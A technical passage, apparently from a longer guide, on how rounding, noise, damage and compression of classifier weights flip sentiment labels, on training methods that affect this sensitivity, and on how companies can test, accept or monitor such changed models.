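### Protecting the weights

A file hash is a short code that a program calculates from every bit of a file. With a secure hash function such as SHA-256, any change to the file will in practice produce a different code. Users can compare the hash of their copy with one that the developer published through a trusted channel. This detects damage and tampering that occurred after the developer calculated the hash, but not earlier changes to the file or changes to the weights after the software has loaded them into memory.

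A rounded model has a different hash from its original, so the developer needs to publish a new hash for it. If no trusted hash exists, a tester can round the original with the same method, settings and software version, then compare the resulting weights with those of the downloaded copy. Any unexplained difference is a reason not to use the copy.

Error-correcting memory is the most direct way to protect weights from isolated memory faults while the classifier is running. It stores extra check bits with each block of data, which usually allow it to correct one wrong bit per block and detect two. It doesn't stop an intruder who can write to memory through ordinary software, because the memory then calculates new check bits for the altered weight.

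A range check compares each weight with the smallest and largest values in the original layer. It takes little computation and would catch a weight that had jumped from 0.5 to 32,768. But it misses most reversed signs, and Guo and colleagues deliberately limited their bit errors to values within each layer's normal range. Range checks are therefore useful against accidental exponent errors but weak against deliberate changes.

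Developers can also protect the most sensitive weights, for example by storing several copies of their sign bits and taking a majority vote. Galil and colleagues tested selective protection on image classifiers, against an attack that changed up to ten bits. In a transformer, protecting about 1% of the weights reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 82.3% to 0.2%. In MobileNet-V2, a small network without attention, protecting the same share still left a loss of 44.3%. In a separate test with 100,000 random sign changes, protecting a randomly chosen 20% of the weights barely helped. Galil and colleagues did not test this defense on sentiment classifiers.

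An operator can also run a fixed set of sentences at regular intervals and compare the logits with stored values. If repeated runs on the system normally give identical logits, any difference is a sign that something has changed. This check can reveal memory damage that a file hash would miss but, like a flip test, it misses an edit that affects only a word that isn't in any of the sentences.

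## How training raises or lowers sensitivity to weight changes

The tests so far changed the weights of a finished classifier and ran it without further training. Developers often keep training after a change, for example when they fine-tune a pruned model. Further training can repair damage, but it can also turn a change too small to flip any label into a large disagreement in predictions. Some training methods aim to make the model less sensitive to weight changes.

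### A tiny change followed by more training

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, researchers pretrained a small generative model with 76.8 million parameters for 5,000 steps and saved ten checkpoints. They made two copies of each checkpoint, added random noise to the weights of one, and then trained both on the same texts in the same order. In the main test, the noise changed the weights by about one part in 100,000, less than a hundredth of the change that rounding to bf16 would cause.

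After 200 more steps, the copies made at step 2,000 differed on 35.7% of top predictions and on 16.2% of the answers to three multiple-choice benchmarks. The copies made at step 4,000 differed much less. After 1,000 more steps, they differed on 1% to 1.5% of top predictions, compared with about 27% for the copies made at step 2,000.

Most changes in output occurred where the model was nearly undecided, so the average losses of the two copies differed by at most 0.06. On 200 questions from one benchmark, 28 answers changed but accuracy stayed at 56.0%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model's margins were probably small, and an accurate sentiment classifier might flip far fewer labels.

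The difference between the copies grows because a changed weight changes the gradient, which changes the next update, which changes the weights further. The optimizer, which turns gradients into updates, also keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. When the researchers perturbed only these averages, the copies drifted apart about as much. Resuming training from a saved model therefore requires restoring the optimizer's averages as well as the weights.

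The late checkpoint may have been stable mainly because its remaining updates were small. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell during training. Across the ten checkpoints, the learning rate correlated at 0.984 with how far the copies' updates had diverged by the end, while the paper's own sensitivity score correlated at 0.640. When the researchers compared checkpoints from different runs at the same step and with nearly the same learning rate, those with higher sensitivity scores did not show more disagreement.

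The effect was much smaller in OLMo, a pretrained model with 1.485 billion parameters. Its copies disagreed on about 2.3% of top predictions after both 200 and 1,000 steps, and on 0.2% to 1.5% of benchmark answers. The small model's 35.7% comes from its most sensitive checkpoint, whereas the OLMo figures cover 28 combinations of checkpoint and perturbation, so the difference between the models may be smaller than it appears. In a version of the OLMo test with another optimizer, training the copies on different texts changed 8.7% of top predictions, while noise changed at most 1.9%.

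Lowering the learning rate and weakening the optimizer's memory during sensitive stretches of training prevented most of the drift. In the small model, disagreement on top predictions fell from 35.7% to 0.83%, and disagreement on benchmark answers fell from 16.2% to 0.07%. But the model also learned less. Its validation loss was 0.11 higher (12% higher perplexity), and each training step took 21% longer. Choosing the stretches by gradient size instead of the sensitivity score worked about as well, with 0.76% disagreement at nearly the same loss.

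### Noise during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also magnify small differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on five GLUE tasks, including SST-2, starting from versions with 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. In each experiment, they added noise to one of two identical copies and otherwise trained both the same way.

They measured the loss barrier between the two finished networks by mixing the networks' weights in different proportions and calculating the loss of each mixture. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the half-and-half mixture has a loss of 0.5, the barrier is at least 0.4. A large barrier means training took the copies to separate low-loss regions.

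Noise early in fine-tuning produced larger barriers than noise late in fine-tuning. On QNLI and RTE, the copies with the most pretraining had the largest barriers, so more pretraining did not always help.

The experiment gives no estimate of how many SST-2 labels would change, because a barrier does not measure the flip rate. Kwok and colleagues point out that two networks with no barrier between them can still perform differently on individual examples. Networks could also agree on most labels despite a large barrier.

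### Fine-tuning after serious damage

Han, Zhang and Simion (2024), in *Healing Powers of BERT*, tested how well fine-tuning repairs much larger damage. They replaced the weights in some of BERT-base's twelve layers with random starting values, then fine-tuned the whole network for ten passes over the data. The table shows the F1 scores on SST-2, which are close to accuracy because the classes are balanced.

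| Layers replaced | Starting from the bottom | Starting from the top |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 3 | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 83.3% | 87.9% |
| 9 | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| all 12 | 75.2% | 75.2% |

Fine-tuning almost made up for the loss of the top three layers, but not for the loss of six or more. Damage to the bottom layers did more lasting harm, probably because every later layer depends on them. Pretraining used billions of words, so 56,000 labeled texts can't have been enough for the repaired networks to relearn everything they had learned from it. Small damage is easier to repair, as *BERT Busters* showed with outlier dimensions.

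These scores are not directly comparable with results on SST-2's usual 872 validation sentences. Han and colleagues made their own test set of 12,000 items, most of which must come from SST-2's training phrases because the official validation and test sets are much smaller. Many of those phrases come from the same sentences, so some test phrases may overlap with phrases used for training.

Fine-tuning sometimes failed completely. With the bottom half of BERT-large replaced, the F1 score on IMDB was 34.0%, lower than with three quarters replaced. The researchers suggest that the middle layers of BERT-large may be unusually sensitive. The model probably collapsed to predicting one label, because a classifier that always gives the same answer on a balanced two-class test set has a weighted F1 of 33.3%, the average of 66.7% on one class and zero on the other.

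A repaired classifier can also give different answers from the original even when their F1 scores are close, as the retrained copies of Laya did.

### Does longer pretraining make a model more sensitive?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make a model's weights more sensitive to noise. They pretrained generative models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights.

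In the main results, for a model with 30 million parameters, the same noise raised perplexity more after longer pretraining. Without noise, perplexity always fell as pretraining continued. With enough noise, it fell and then rose, because the growing damage from the noise eventually outweighed the improvement from pretraining. The rise began earlier in pretraining when the noise was larger.

They explain the effect with a simplified network of two layers and no nonlinear functions, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Suppose each layer's matrix has *d* rows and columns and receives noise with standard deviation γ. In the ideal case, learning a pattern of strength *s* changes the squared error of the noisy network by

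(2dγ² − s) × s.

The term −*s*² is the improvement from learning the pattern, and 2*d*γ²*s* is the extra error from noise in the weights that encode it. With *d* = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2*d*γ² is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the error by 3, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. The network gains from learning strong patterns but would do better without the weak ones, which it learns last.

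This result does not necessarily conflict with the stability of late checkpoints in the November 2026 study, because the two experiments measure different things. Springer and colleagues measured the damage immediately after adding noise. The later study trained both copies further and measured how far they drifted apart, which depends heavily on the learning rate. A model could be more easily damaged by noise but drift less when its updates are small.

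The evidence from larger models is mixed. After instruction tuning, OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than OLMo-1B pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. The OLMo-1B versions were checkpoints from a single training run, so their learning rates differed, which may have contributed to the result.

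The researchers fine-tuned the small models on one sentiment dataset, MR, which contains film reviews, and chose the best learning rate for each amount of pretraining. With very long pretraining, the fine-tuned model became worse at predicting ordinary web text, but the researchers don't report a similar decline on the reviews. They measured perplexity throughout, so the number of flipped labels is unknown. The noise also had the same absolute size for every model, so a change in the typical size of the weights during pretraining could explain part of the trend.

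### Random seeds and averaged weights

In *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) fine-tuned ALBERT-large on SST-2 ten times, changing only the random seed, to measure how much randomness in fine-tuning matters. Nine of the classifiers scored between 94.2% and 95.1% on the validation set, and the tenth scored 90.8%.

They then repeated the ten runs with stochastic weight averaging. Each run began with two ordinary passes over the data. The learning rate then stayed constant, and the final classifier used the average of the weights saved at the end of each pass. If training circles around a low-loss region, the average should lie closer to the region's center than any single set of weights.

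Averaging slightly improved accuracy for seven of the ten seeds. Without the outlier, mean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 94.8%, which is between one and two more correct sentences out of the 872 in the validation set. The researchers also used this set to choose the learning rate for averaging, so the true gain may be smaller.

Averaging did little to make the classifiers agree. Khurana and colleagues measured agreement on errors with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if all the classifiers make the same mistakes and about 0 if their mistakes overlap only by chance. Without the outlier, averaging raised kappa from 0.388 to 0.411. If they calculated the 0.388 over all 872 sentences, classifiers from two ordinary seeds disagreed on about 6% of them. If they used only sentences that at least one classifier got wrong, the disagreement was lower.

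In an early comparison with four seeds, kappa rose from 0.227 to 0.360, but most of the gain disappeared when the researchers added five more seeds. Comparisons of training methods that use three or four seeds can therefore easily mislead.

They also wrote sets of simple sentences, each set testing one skill. Averaging lowered most error rates, but two of the classifiers became worse at handling negation. Nearly all the classifiers mistook frightening horror films for bad ones, and averaging didn't correct this because every run had learned the same mistake.

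These experiments compared separately trained classifiers without perturbing their weights. They show that averaging weights does not make classifiers trained from different seeds interchangeable, but they did not test whether an averaged classifier would keep more of its predicted labels after its weights are rounded.

### Accuracy, changed texts and changed weights

Researchers describe several training methods as making models more robust, but they may mean any of these properties:

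- higher accuracy on ordinary test texts
- higher accuracy when someone alters the texts
- fewer flipped labels when the weights change.

A method can improve one kind of robustness without improving the others. For example, the 8-bit BERT classifier in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* resisted word replacements better than the original model, even though it predicted different labels from the original on many inputs.

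The experiments below differ in which of these properties they measured, and none of them counted flips in a sentiment classifier.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, looks for weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. Its goal is to find the weights *w* that minimize

max L(w + ε), over all changes ε of length at most ρ,

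where *L* is the training loss and ρ is the size of the neighborhood.

Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so each training step uses an approximation:

1. Calculate the gradient *g* at the current weights and move a distance ρ uphill, to w′ = w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Calculate the gradient at w′, return to *w*, and use that gradient for an ordinary downhill update.

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, explain why the method only approximates its stated goal. It calculates the gradient at w′ but applies it to *w*, ignoring that w′ moves when *w* does. In their plots of the loss around image classifiers, the gradient from w′ pointed toward the worst nearby weights more accurately than the ordinary gradient did, but it was still often inaccurate. Taking several uphill steps could make the direction worse.

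The method should lead to flat minima, where the curvature is low and an error in the weights therefore raises the loss less. The usual argument that it improves test accuracy is similar. The loss on new texts has its minimum at slightly different weights than the training loss, and in a flat region this difference raises the loss only a little.

Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, tested SAM on four sizes of T5, a transformer that outputs class labels as text.

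| Parameters | GLUE average, ordinary | GLUE average, SAM | SST-2, ordinary | SST-2, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 79.8 | 79.9 | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| 250 million | 84.7 | 85.1 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 800 million | 86.2 | 88.3 | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| 3 billion | 89.9 | 90.2 | 96.3% | 96.9% |

The GLUE average rose for every model size. The largest gain was 2.1 points, and nearly half of it came from a single task, CoLA. The SST-2 scores hardly changed, with the largest gain being about five sentences out of 872. Bahri and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the ALBERT results show that a new seed alone can change SST-2 accuracy by a similar amount.

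SAM needs two gradients for each update, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Bahri and colleagues used only a quarter of each batch for the uphill step, and training then took about 25% longer than without SAM. *EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the added computation further by reusing a running average of earlier uphill steps. It applied this to LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. With RoBERTa-large, the average GLUE score was 1.0% higher than with ordinary LoRA and 0.5% higher than with full fine-tuning.

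These GLUE results are all accuracies or similar scores, measured on unaltered texts with unaltered weights. SAM's uphill step changes the weights during training, so SAM might reduce how often weight noise flips a prediction, but neither team tested this.

### Why low sharpness may not mean fewer flips

The main objection to sharpness is that it depends on how the weights are scaled. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rescaling the weights of a network that performs well on new data can make its sharpness arbitrarily high without changing its output.

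In BERT's attention layers, multiplying all the query weights and biases by 10 and dividing all the key weights and biases by 10 leaves every product of a query and a key unchanged, and so every label. If one query weight and one key weight both equal 1, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each weight cause an error of about 0.14 in their product. After rescaling, the weights are 10 and 0.1, and errors of the same absolute size cause an error of about 1.0.

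With relative noise of 10%, the error in the product is 0.14 before and after rescaling. Rescaling doesn't change the error from rounding either when each matrix has its own scale, because the distance between rounding levels scales with the weights. A network can therefore look much sharper under absolute noise without being any more sensitive to rounding. ASAM, a variant of SAM, addresses this by adjusting the perturbation to the size of the weights.

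High confidence can also make the loss flatter without making labels more stable. Doubling the output layer's weights and biases doesn't change how often noise in earlier layers flips a label, because the margin and its typical shift both double. But it lowers the curvature of the loss, which for one text is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*g*², where *p* is the predicted probability and *g* is the slope of the margin along a weight in an earlier layer. For a text with a margin of 3.17, *p*(1 − *p*) falls from 0.039 to 0.0018 and *g*² quadruples, so the curvature falls by more than 80%.

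### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation applies the same idea to texts that have also been made harder to classify. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used it to protect BERT classifiers against attackers who replace words. The basic goal is to find weights that minimize the average over the training texts of

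max L(w + ε, x′, y), over all changes ε of length at most ρ,

where *x*′ is an altered text and *y* is its correct label. To alter a text, the method changes its word vectors in whichever direction raises the loss. Their version takes ten such steps for each batch, changing both the weights and the word vectors each time. It also carries part of the weight change over from one batch to the next.

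The table compares this with ordinary training and with two simpler defenses. The TextFooler attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the label changes. The results are averages over three runs.

| Training | SST-2, ordinary texts | SST-2, under TextFooler | IMDB, ordinary texts | IMDB, under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 11.8% | 92.1% | 8.5% |
| Changed word vectors only | 92.4% | 13.3% | 93.3% | 15.8% |
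| With earlier weight-perturbation method | 92.4% | 14.8% | 93.3% | 18.8% |
| With accumulated weight changes | 92.0% | 31.3% | 93.2% | 36.0% |

The full method nearly tripled accuracy under attack on SST-2 and more than quadrupled it on IMDB, while barely changing accuracy on ordinary texts. On AG News, a topic-classification dataset, it did no better than the simpler weight-perturbation method (31.4% versus 32.0%). Attacks still succeeded on most reviews in every case.

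The main drawback is longer training time, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation. As written, the algorithm calculates gradients twice in each of the ten steps, or about 20 times per batch, compared with once in ordinary training.

They changed the weights only during training and altered only the texts in their tests, so the results are evidence of resistance to word replacement, and the effect on flips caused by weight changes is unknown. Some benefit is plausible because each step, though it moves a layer's weights by only 0.001% of their total length, follows the gradient. In the linear account, random noise in a 768 by 768 matrix would have to be 768 times as long to shift the loss as much. If all ten steps pointed the same way, they would have about the same effect as random noise of 8% of the weights' length, which is similar to the 4-bit rounding error in the earlier example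 without a large weight.

### Noise-aware training for analog hardware

Noise-aware training is the method most directly aimed at weight changes. For each batch, the training program draws random errors like those expected from the hardware, adds them to the weights and calculates the loss. The goal is to minimize the average loss of the noisy network:

E[L(w + ε, x, y)],

where the average covers the random errors ε as well as the training examples. SAM prepares for the worst change within a certain distance, whereas noise-aware training prepares for typical ones.

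*ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2027) tests this method in simulations of analog chips and introduces a version that uses a clean, frozen copy of the network as a teacher. The training loss for this version combines the usual penalty for wrong labels with two KL divergences between the clean and noisy networks, one for their output probabilities and one for their attention patterns.

Their main test used a small transformer that sorts images into 100 classes. Except in the first row, they trained each network with the noise level they used in the test.

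| Training | 5% noise | 10% noise | 15% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.3% | 64.3% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Noise-aware | 85.0% | 79.2% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| Noise-aware, matching outputs | 87.2% | 82.7% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Noise-aware, matching outputs and attention | 87.6% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 70.1% |

Training with noise greatly improved accuracy at high noise levels. At 5% noise, however, noise training without attention matching did slightly worse than training without noise. Training for strong noise also reduced accuracy on a chip with little noise. After training with 20% noise, the network without attention matching scored 69.6% when run without noise, compared with 79.3% for the version with it. A developer therefore needs a good estimate of the chip's noise before choosing how much noise to train with.

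Matching the clean network's attention helped most when the noise was strong. Yao and colleagues found that noise changed attention most in the last four of the twelve layers, and that larger changes went with larger losses of accuracy (correlation 0.96). This agrees with Rahman and Qian's results for text classifiers.

The extra matching does not slow the finished network, but it made training take 82.9% longer than plain noise-aware training. Matching only the last four layers reduced the extra time to 40.8% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points.

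The version with a teacher is also the closest of these methods to training for fewer flips. KL divergence penalizes the noisy network for any departure from the original's probabilities, while a penalty for wrong labels doesn't encourage it to keep the original's mistakes. The method worked about as well without the penalty for wrong labels, averaging 80.2% accuracy compared with 80.1% with it, so a company could try it on its own reviews without labeling them. Yao and colleagues measured accuracy under changed weights but did not count how many predictions matched the clean network's.

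The results for language are less encouraging. With 20% noise, matching attention reduced the perplexity of Pythia-160M, a small generative model, from 7,682 to 1,813, which is still too high for practical use. The researchers did not test sentiment data. Training with noise did not fully protect Lammie and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier, which still lost accuracy on SST-2.

### How to test a training method for flips

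A direct test would be to fine-tune a sentiment classifier with and without the method, using about ten seeds for each, since four seeds gave a misleading result for weight averaging. Every classifier would then get the same rounding and relative noise and be compared with its own unchanged version, because classifiers trained with different seeds disagree even before their weights are changed.

The tester should also record the margins and their typical shift σ in both groups, to check whether the method has widened margins relative to σ for texts closest to the decision boundary.

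## Deciding whether to deploy a sentiment model whose weights have changed

Whether a changed model is fit to deploy depends on how a company uses the labels. A few flipped labels can be harmless in a monthly chart but can cause problems in a system that answers each customer.

### Net shift and individual flips

Suppose rounding a classifier's weights changes its predictions for 11 of the 872 SST-2 validation sentences, 7 from positive to negative and 4 from negative to positive.

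| | In 872 sentences | Per 100,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | 7 | 803 |
| Negative to positive | 4 | 459 |
| All flips | 11 | 1,261 |
| Net fall in positive labels | 3 | 344 |

For a company that tracks the average sentiment of its reviews, the net shift is what matters. Eight of the 11 flips cancel out, so the share of positive labels falls by only 0.34 percentage points. All 11 flips matter when a system acts on individual reviews. If it forwards negative reviews to a support team, about 460 in every 100,000 reviews no longer reach the team and about 800 others now do.

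The standard error of the net shift here is about √11 / 872, or 0.38 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.4. A company that needs its mood index to stay within half a point would have to test more sentences to check that it does.

A more accurate model can still shift a sentiment index. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an update that raises accuracy by 2 points. The share of texts that are negative but labeled positive falls by 3 points, while the share that are positive but labeled negative rises by 1 point. Both changes lower the share of positive labels, by 4 points in total. On a chart, this would look like a sudden drop in customers' mood. A company can avoid this false alarm by relabeling its older reviews with the new model.

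### An acceptance decision

The 95% Wilson interval for 11 flips in 872 sentences runs from 0.7% to 2.2%. If live text resembles the test set, the company can expect between 700 and 2,200 changed labels per 100,000 reviews.

The tester first compares this result with the noise floor, which is the number of labels that flip between repeated runs of the same model. If a restart flips 3 labels, the excess is 8 of the 11 flips, or 0.9% of all labels. This is a rough guide because the effects of the restart and the weight change can partly cancel. The limit should apply to all 11 flips, since customers experience all of them.

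Blagojevich and Sunderland also calculate intervals for the excess. For the FP8 version of their smaller model, the excess over a restart was 1.92 points, with an interval from 1.33 to 2.50. If such an interval includes zero, the test has not distinguished the weight change from an ordinary restart.

The company should set its limit before seeing the result. It can accept the model in the example if the limit is 2.5%, because the whole interval lies below that, and should reject it if the limit is 0.5%, because the whole interval lies above. A limit of 2% falls inside the interval, so the sample is too small to decide. If the true rate is 1.26%, a new test needs about 2,500 texts for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 2%. The texts don't need correct labels, so the company can take them from its own reviews. It should decide how many to use in advance, because adding texts until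 the model passes would let too many bad models through.

The tester also needs labeled sentences to check accuracy. Eleven flips can lower test-set accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The loss would be significant in the one-sided paired test only if at least 9 of the 11 flips went from right to wrong.

Khan and Tiwari used a written rule of this kind for Laya. Their top tier requires the upper limit on the flip rate to be at most 1.5% and the interval for the change in calibration error to lie within one point of zero. An 8-bit version with 8 flips in 1,494 decisions passed. A version with four layers removed had 6 flips but failed because the change in its calibration error was too uncertain. They recommend confirming a pass on fresh items. If 300 items produce no flips, the true rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence.

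### Choosing the test texts

The interval does not account for differences between film reviews and other text, such as complaints about phones. Laya's answers flipped several times more often on unfamiliar questions, mainly because its margins were smaller. Difficulty has a similar effect in generative models. Dutta and colleagues found that one 4-bit quantization method flipped 8% to 16% of answers on a hard knowledge test and 3% to 6% on an easier one.

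A sentiment test should therefore include every product area and language that the classifier handles, each in a separate group large enough to measure. It should also include mixed opinions, such as "The screen is gorgeous but the battery dies by noon". Such a review probably has a small margin because it contains evidence for both labels. Negated opinions, such as "I wouldn't call it bad", need their own group because the classifier has to combine several words correctly to interpret them. The ALBERT experiments showed that a change in training can make a classifier worse at negation even when its overall accuracy improves.

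A general sample may contain too few of these texts. If 44 of 872 sentences contain negation and none of their predictions flip, the true flip rate for negated sentences could be as high as 6.6% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 2% takes about 150 negated sentences without a flip.

The tester can then weight each group by its share of live traffic to get an overall flip rate. Suppose 90% of reviews are in English, with a flip rate of 1%, and 10% are in Spanish, with a rate of 6%. The overall rate is 1.5%, so the model might pass a limit of 2% even though labels change six times as often for Spanish reviews. Setting a limit for each language would prevent the overall rate from hiding this difference.

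### Unequal effects on languages and groups

Compression can affect languages unequally, but the size of the difference depends on the method. When Khan and Tiwari used 4-bit weights with one scale per channel, the flip rate was 6.1 points higher for non-English or mixed-language texts than for their other synthetic texts (95% interval 2.5 to 9.6). With one scale per 32 weights, the difference was 1.5 points, which could be chance.

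Pruning studies also found that the effect depends on how much of the model is removed. *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models* (2022) tested a model that tags names in text. With 50% to 70% of its weights removed, the model scored slightly higher than before on 26 of 40 languages. With heavier pruning, scores fell most for the languages with the least fine-tuning data.

*On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* (2021) reports that removing half the attention heads lowered performance by only about 2% when training and test texts were in the same language. The losses were larger when the model had to transfer what it had learned to another language, and for languages with little pretraining data. A classifier trained mostly on English reviews and used on Swahili ones would risk these larger losses.

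A model's bias can rise for some demographic groups and fall for others while the average hardly changes. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) used a benchmark of questions that measure reliance on stereotypes, and found that rounding a 13-billion-parameter generative model to 8 bits raised its bias score for age by 9.4 but lowered the score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested 11 compression methods on three newer generative models and again found opposite shifts across groups while the average stayed stable. They also review conflicting earlier results, in which compression sometimes increased errors on underrepresented groups and sometimes made models fairer.

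These studies measured tagging or question answering, so they do not predict how a sentiment classifier will behave. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) is more relevant, though it measures the sentiment of text that models write about different groups rather than how well they label reviews. Rounding affected sentiment uniformly across gender and racial groups. It raised sentiment for some religious groups and lowered it for others, but the average stayed positive for all of them.

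A tester can check a sentiment classifier directly with sets of reviews that are identical except for a name, a religion or another sign of group membership. The tester needs to count label flips in each direction for each group. If 20 of 500 reviews in one group become negative and 20 of 500 in another become positive, the net shift is zero, but the first group now appears less satisfied and the second more satisfied.

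### After a failed test

A smaller model that fails the test can sometimes still be used. If the flips come from a few sensitive layers, the developer can keep those layers in higher precision. This removed most of the flips in the 8-bit version of Laya that also rounded the values between layers. The repaired version took 75 milliseconds per text in batches of 16, compared with 58 for the fully rounded version and 114 for the original. These times are approximate because other programs were running on the same machine.

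When the labels are stable but the probabilities have moved, refitting the threshold may be enough. Suppose a company sends a review to a person if the top probability is below 0.90, which covers 10% of reviews. After the weight change, the company can find the probability below which 10% of recent reviews now fall and use that as the new threshold. This keeps the workload the same without labeled data. It doesn't reverse any label flips, and the reviews below the new threshold may differ from those below the old one.

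Retraining can repair deeper damage, and training a damaged model to imitate the original may preserve its answers better than training on stored labels. With 12 layers removed, Laya copies trained to imitate the original flipped 11.4% of decisions on the unfamiliar HR options and were 81.3% accurate. Copies trained on stored labels flipped 15.4% and were 75.8% accurate, while the original was 84.2% accurate. Retraining changes the model again, so the tester has to repeat the acceptance test.

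If these repairs fail or cost more than the smaller model saves, the company should reject the change. It can keep the original model or quantize it less aggressively, such as to 8-bit instead of 4-bit weights.

### Sending low-margin texts to the reference model

Another option is to let the perturbed model label the clear cases and send the rest to the reference model or a person. The rule for deciding which cases are clear has to use the perturbed model's margin, because computing the reference margin would mean running the reference model on every text.

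Suppose the weight change shifts margins by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.4, close to the 0.43 that Khan and Tiwari measured for 6-bit rounding. With a cut-off of two standard deviations, the perturbed model keeps a text only if its chosen label leads by at least 0.8, which for two labels means a probability of at least 0.69.

This rule misses a flip only if the shift moves the margin at least 0.8 past zero. For a text with a reference margin of zero, the chance of this is 2.3%. For a margin of 0.4, the shift has to be at least 1.2, or three standard deviations, and the chance is 0.13%. If margins are spread evenly near zero, the rule catches about 98% of all flips.

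The flip-rate formula also gives the share of reviews that the rule would send to the reference model. For shifts of this size to cause 11 flips in 872 sentences, there must be about 69 sentences per unit of margin near zero. About 55 sentences, or 6.3%, would then fall below the cut-off. Out of 100,000 reviews, the company would send about 6,300 to the reference model, and the expected number of changed labels would fall from about 1,260 to fewer than 30. But the company has to keep both models available, so the rule saves computing time but not storage.

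Blagojevich and Sunderland tested a similar rule with a probability threshold. On public tasks, they matched the original model's answers 99.5% to 99.7% of the time by sending it 17% to 18% of the questions. On their private business data, they had to send 26% to 30%. A company should therefore measure this share on its own texts.

The rule fails in several situations:

- The shifts are larger than expected. With 4-bit grouped rounding, Laya's margins fell by 0.43 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.30. By the same calculation, nearly half of the flips would escape a cut-off of 0.8.
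- The change favors one label. If it lowers the margins of all positive reviews by 0.5, in addition to random shifts of 0.4, about 10% of the flips among those reviews escape instead of 2%.
- A few shifts are extreme. One 4-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter decision model flipped 28 of the 19,233 decisions in which the original had a probability of at least 90%.
- The change shrinks every margin, as removing Laya's top eight layers did. Almost every text then falls below the cut-off until the developer refits the temperature.
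- Someone has edited the weights to change the label for a particular word, because such an edit can produce a wrong label with a large margin.

High confidence is also weaker evidence of a correct answer after compression. Wu and colleagues found that, on factual questions, compressed generative models often remained confident in answers that compression had made wrong. A company using the rule can check for such errors by regularly running the reference model on a random sample of the texts that the perturbed model kept.

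Early exit, which Khan and Tiwari tested on Laya, applies the same idea within a single network. The model stops after 20 of its 28 layers if its prediction has a high enough probability, and otherwise runs all 28. With refitted probabilities, it used 20.4 layers on average for familiar items and flipped 0.8% of decisions. On the unfamiliar benchmark questions, it used 26.3 layers and flipped none. Permanently removing six layers flipped 0.9% of decisions on familiar items and 9.1% on unfamiliar questions. Early exit avoided flips on the unfamiliar questions by running the full model on most of them, so it saved little computation there.

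### Models reached through an API

Many companies use a model through an API, and the provider can change the model without telling them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, rounding, distillation and new hidden instructions as possible changes. Users can't check for changes by comparing file hashes, because they never receive the weights.

Chen, Cai and colleagues tested commercial services for sentiment, speech and facial emotion in 2020 and again in 2021. Accuracy on the same data changed by more than one point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, extended the tests to 2022 and counted changed labels. Amazon's sentiment service changed its labels for about 11% of IMDB reviews, on average, between any two of the three yearly tests, while its accuracy stayed between 78.0% and 79.1%. Baidu's sentiment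 labels did not change.

The changes also varied by language. When the label stayed the same, the Amazon service's confidence tended to rise over time on English reviews and fall on Chinese ones. A company that used one probability threshold for both languages would have sent its staff a different mix of reviews over time. These services may have replaced whole models, so the results are evidence of hidden changes in general rather than of small weight perturbations.

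A fixed test set can reveal such changes. The company chooses a few hundred reviews, stores the service's labels and probabilities, and sends the same reviews again every week. At the start, it should run the set several times to measure how much the outputs vary between identical runs. If an update flips 1% of labels, a set of 300 typical reviews has a 95% chance of containing at least one flip. Adding reviews with small margins makes the test more sensitive, but the company should leave them out when it estimates the overall flip rate.

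If the set has correct labels, the company can compare how often the service makes each kind of mistake, as Chen, Cai and colleagues recommend. Their sampling method divides the texts by label and difficulty, then sends the service more texts from the groups where its answers vary most. To reach the same precision, it needed up to 90% fewer paid requests than random sampling.

Tracking probabilities can be cheaper still. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to generative models and compared the average log probabilities of the first output token. In controlled tests, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at the prices they used, compared with $332 for repeating 100 algebra questions. The one-letter test also separated changed models from unchanged ones better overall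 (91.5% against 87.8% of comparisons), though the intervals for these figures overlap.

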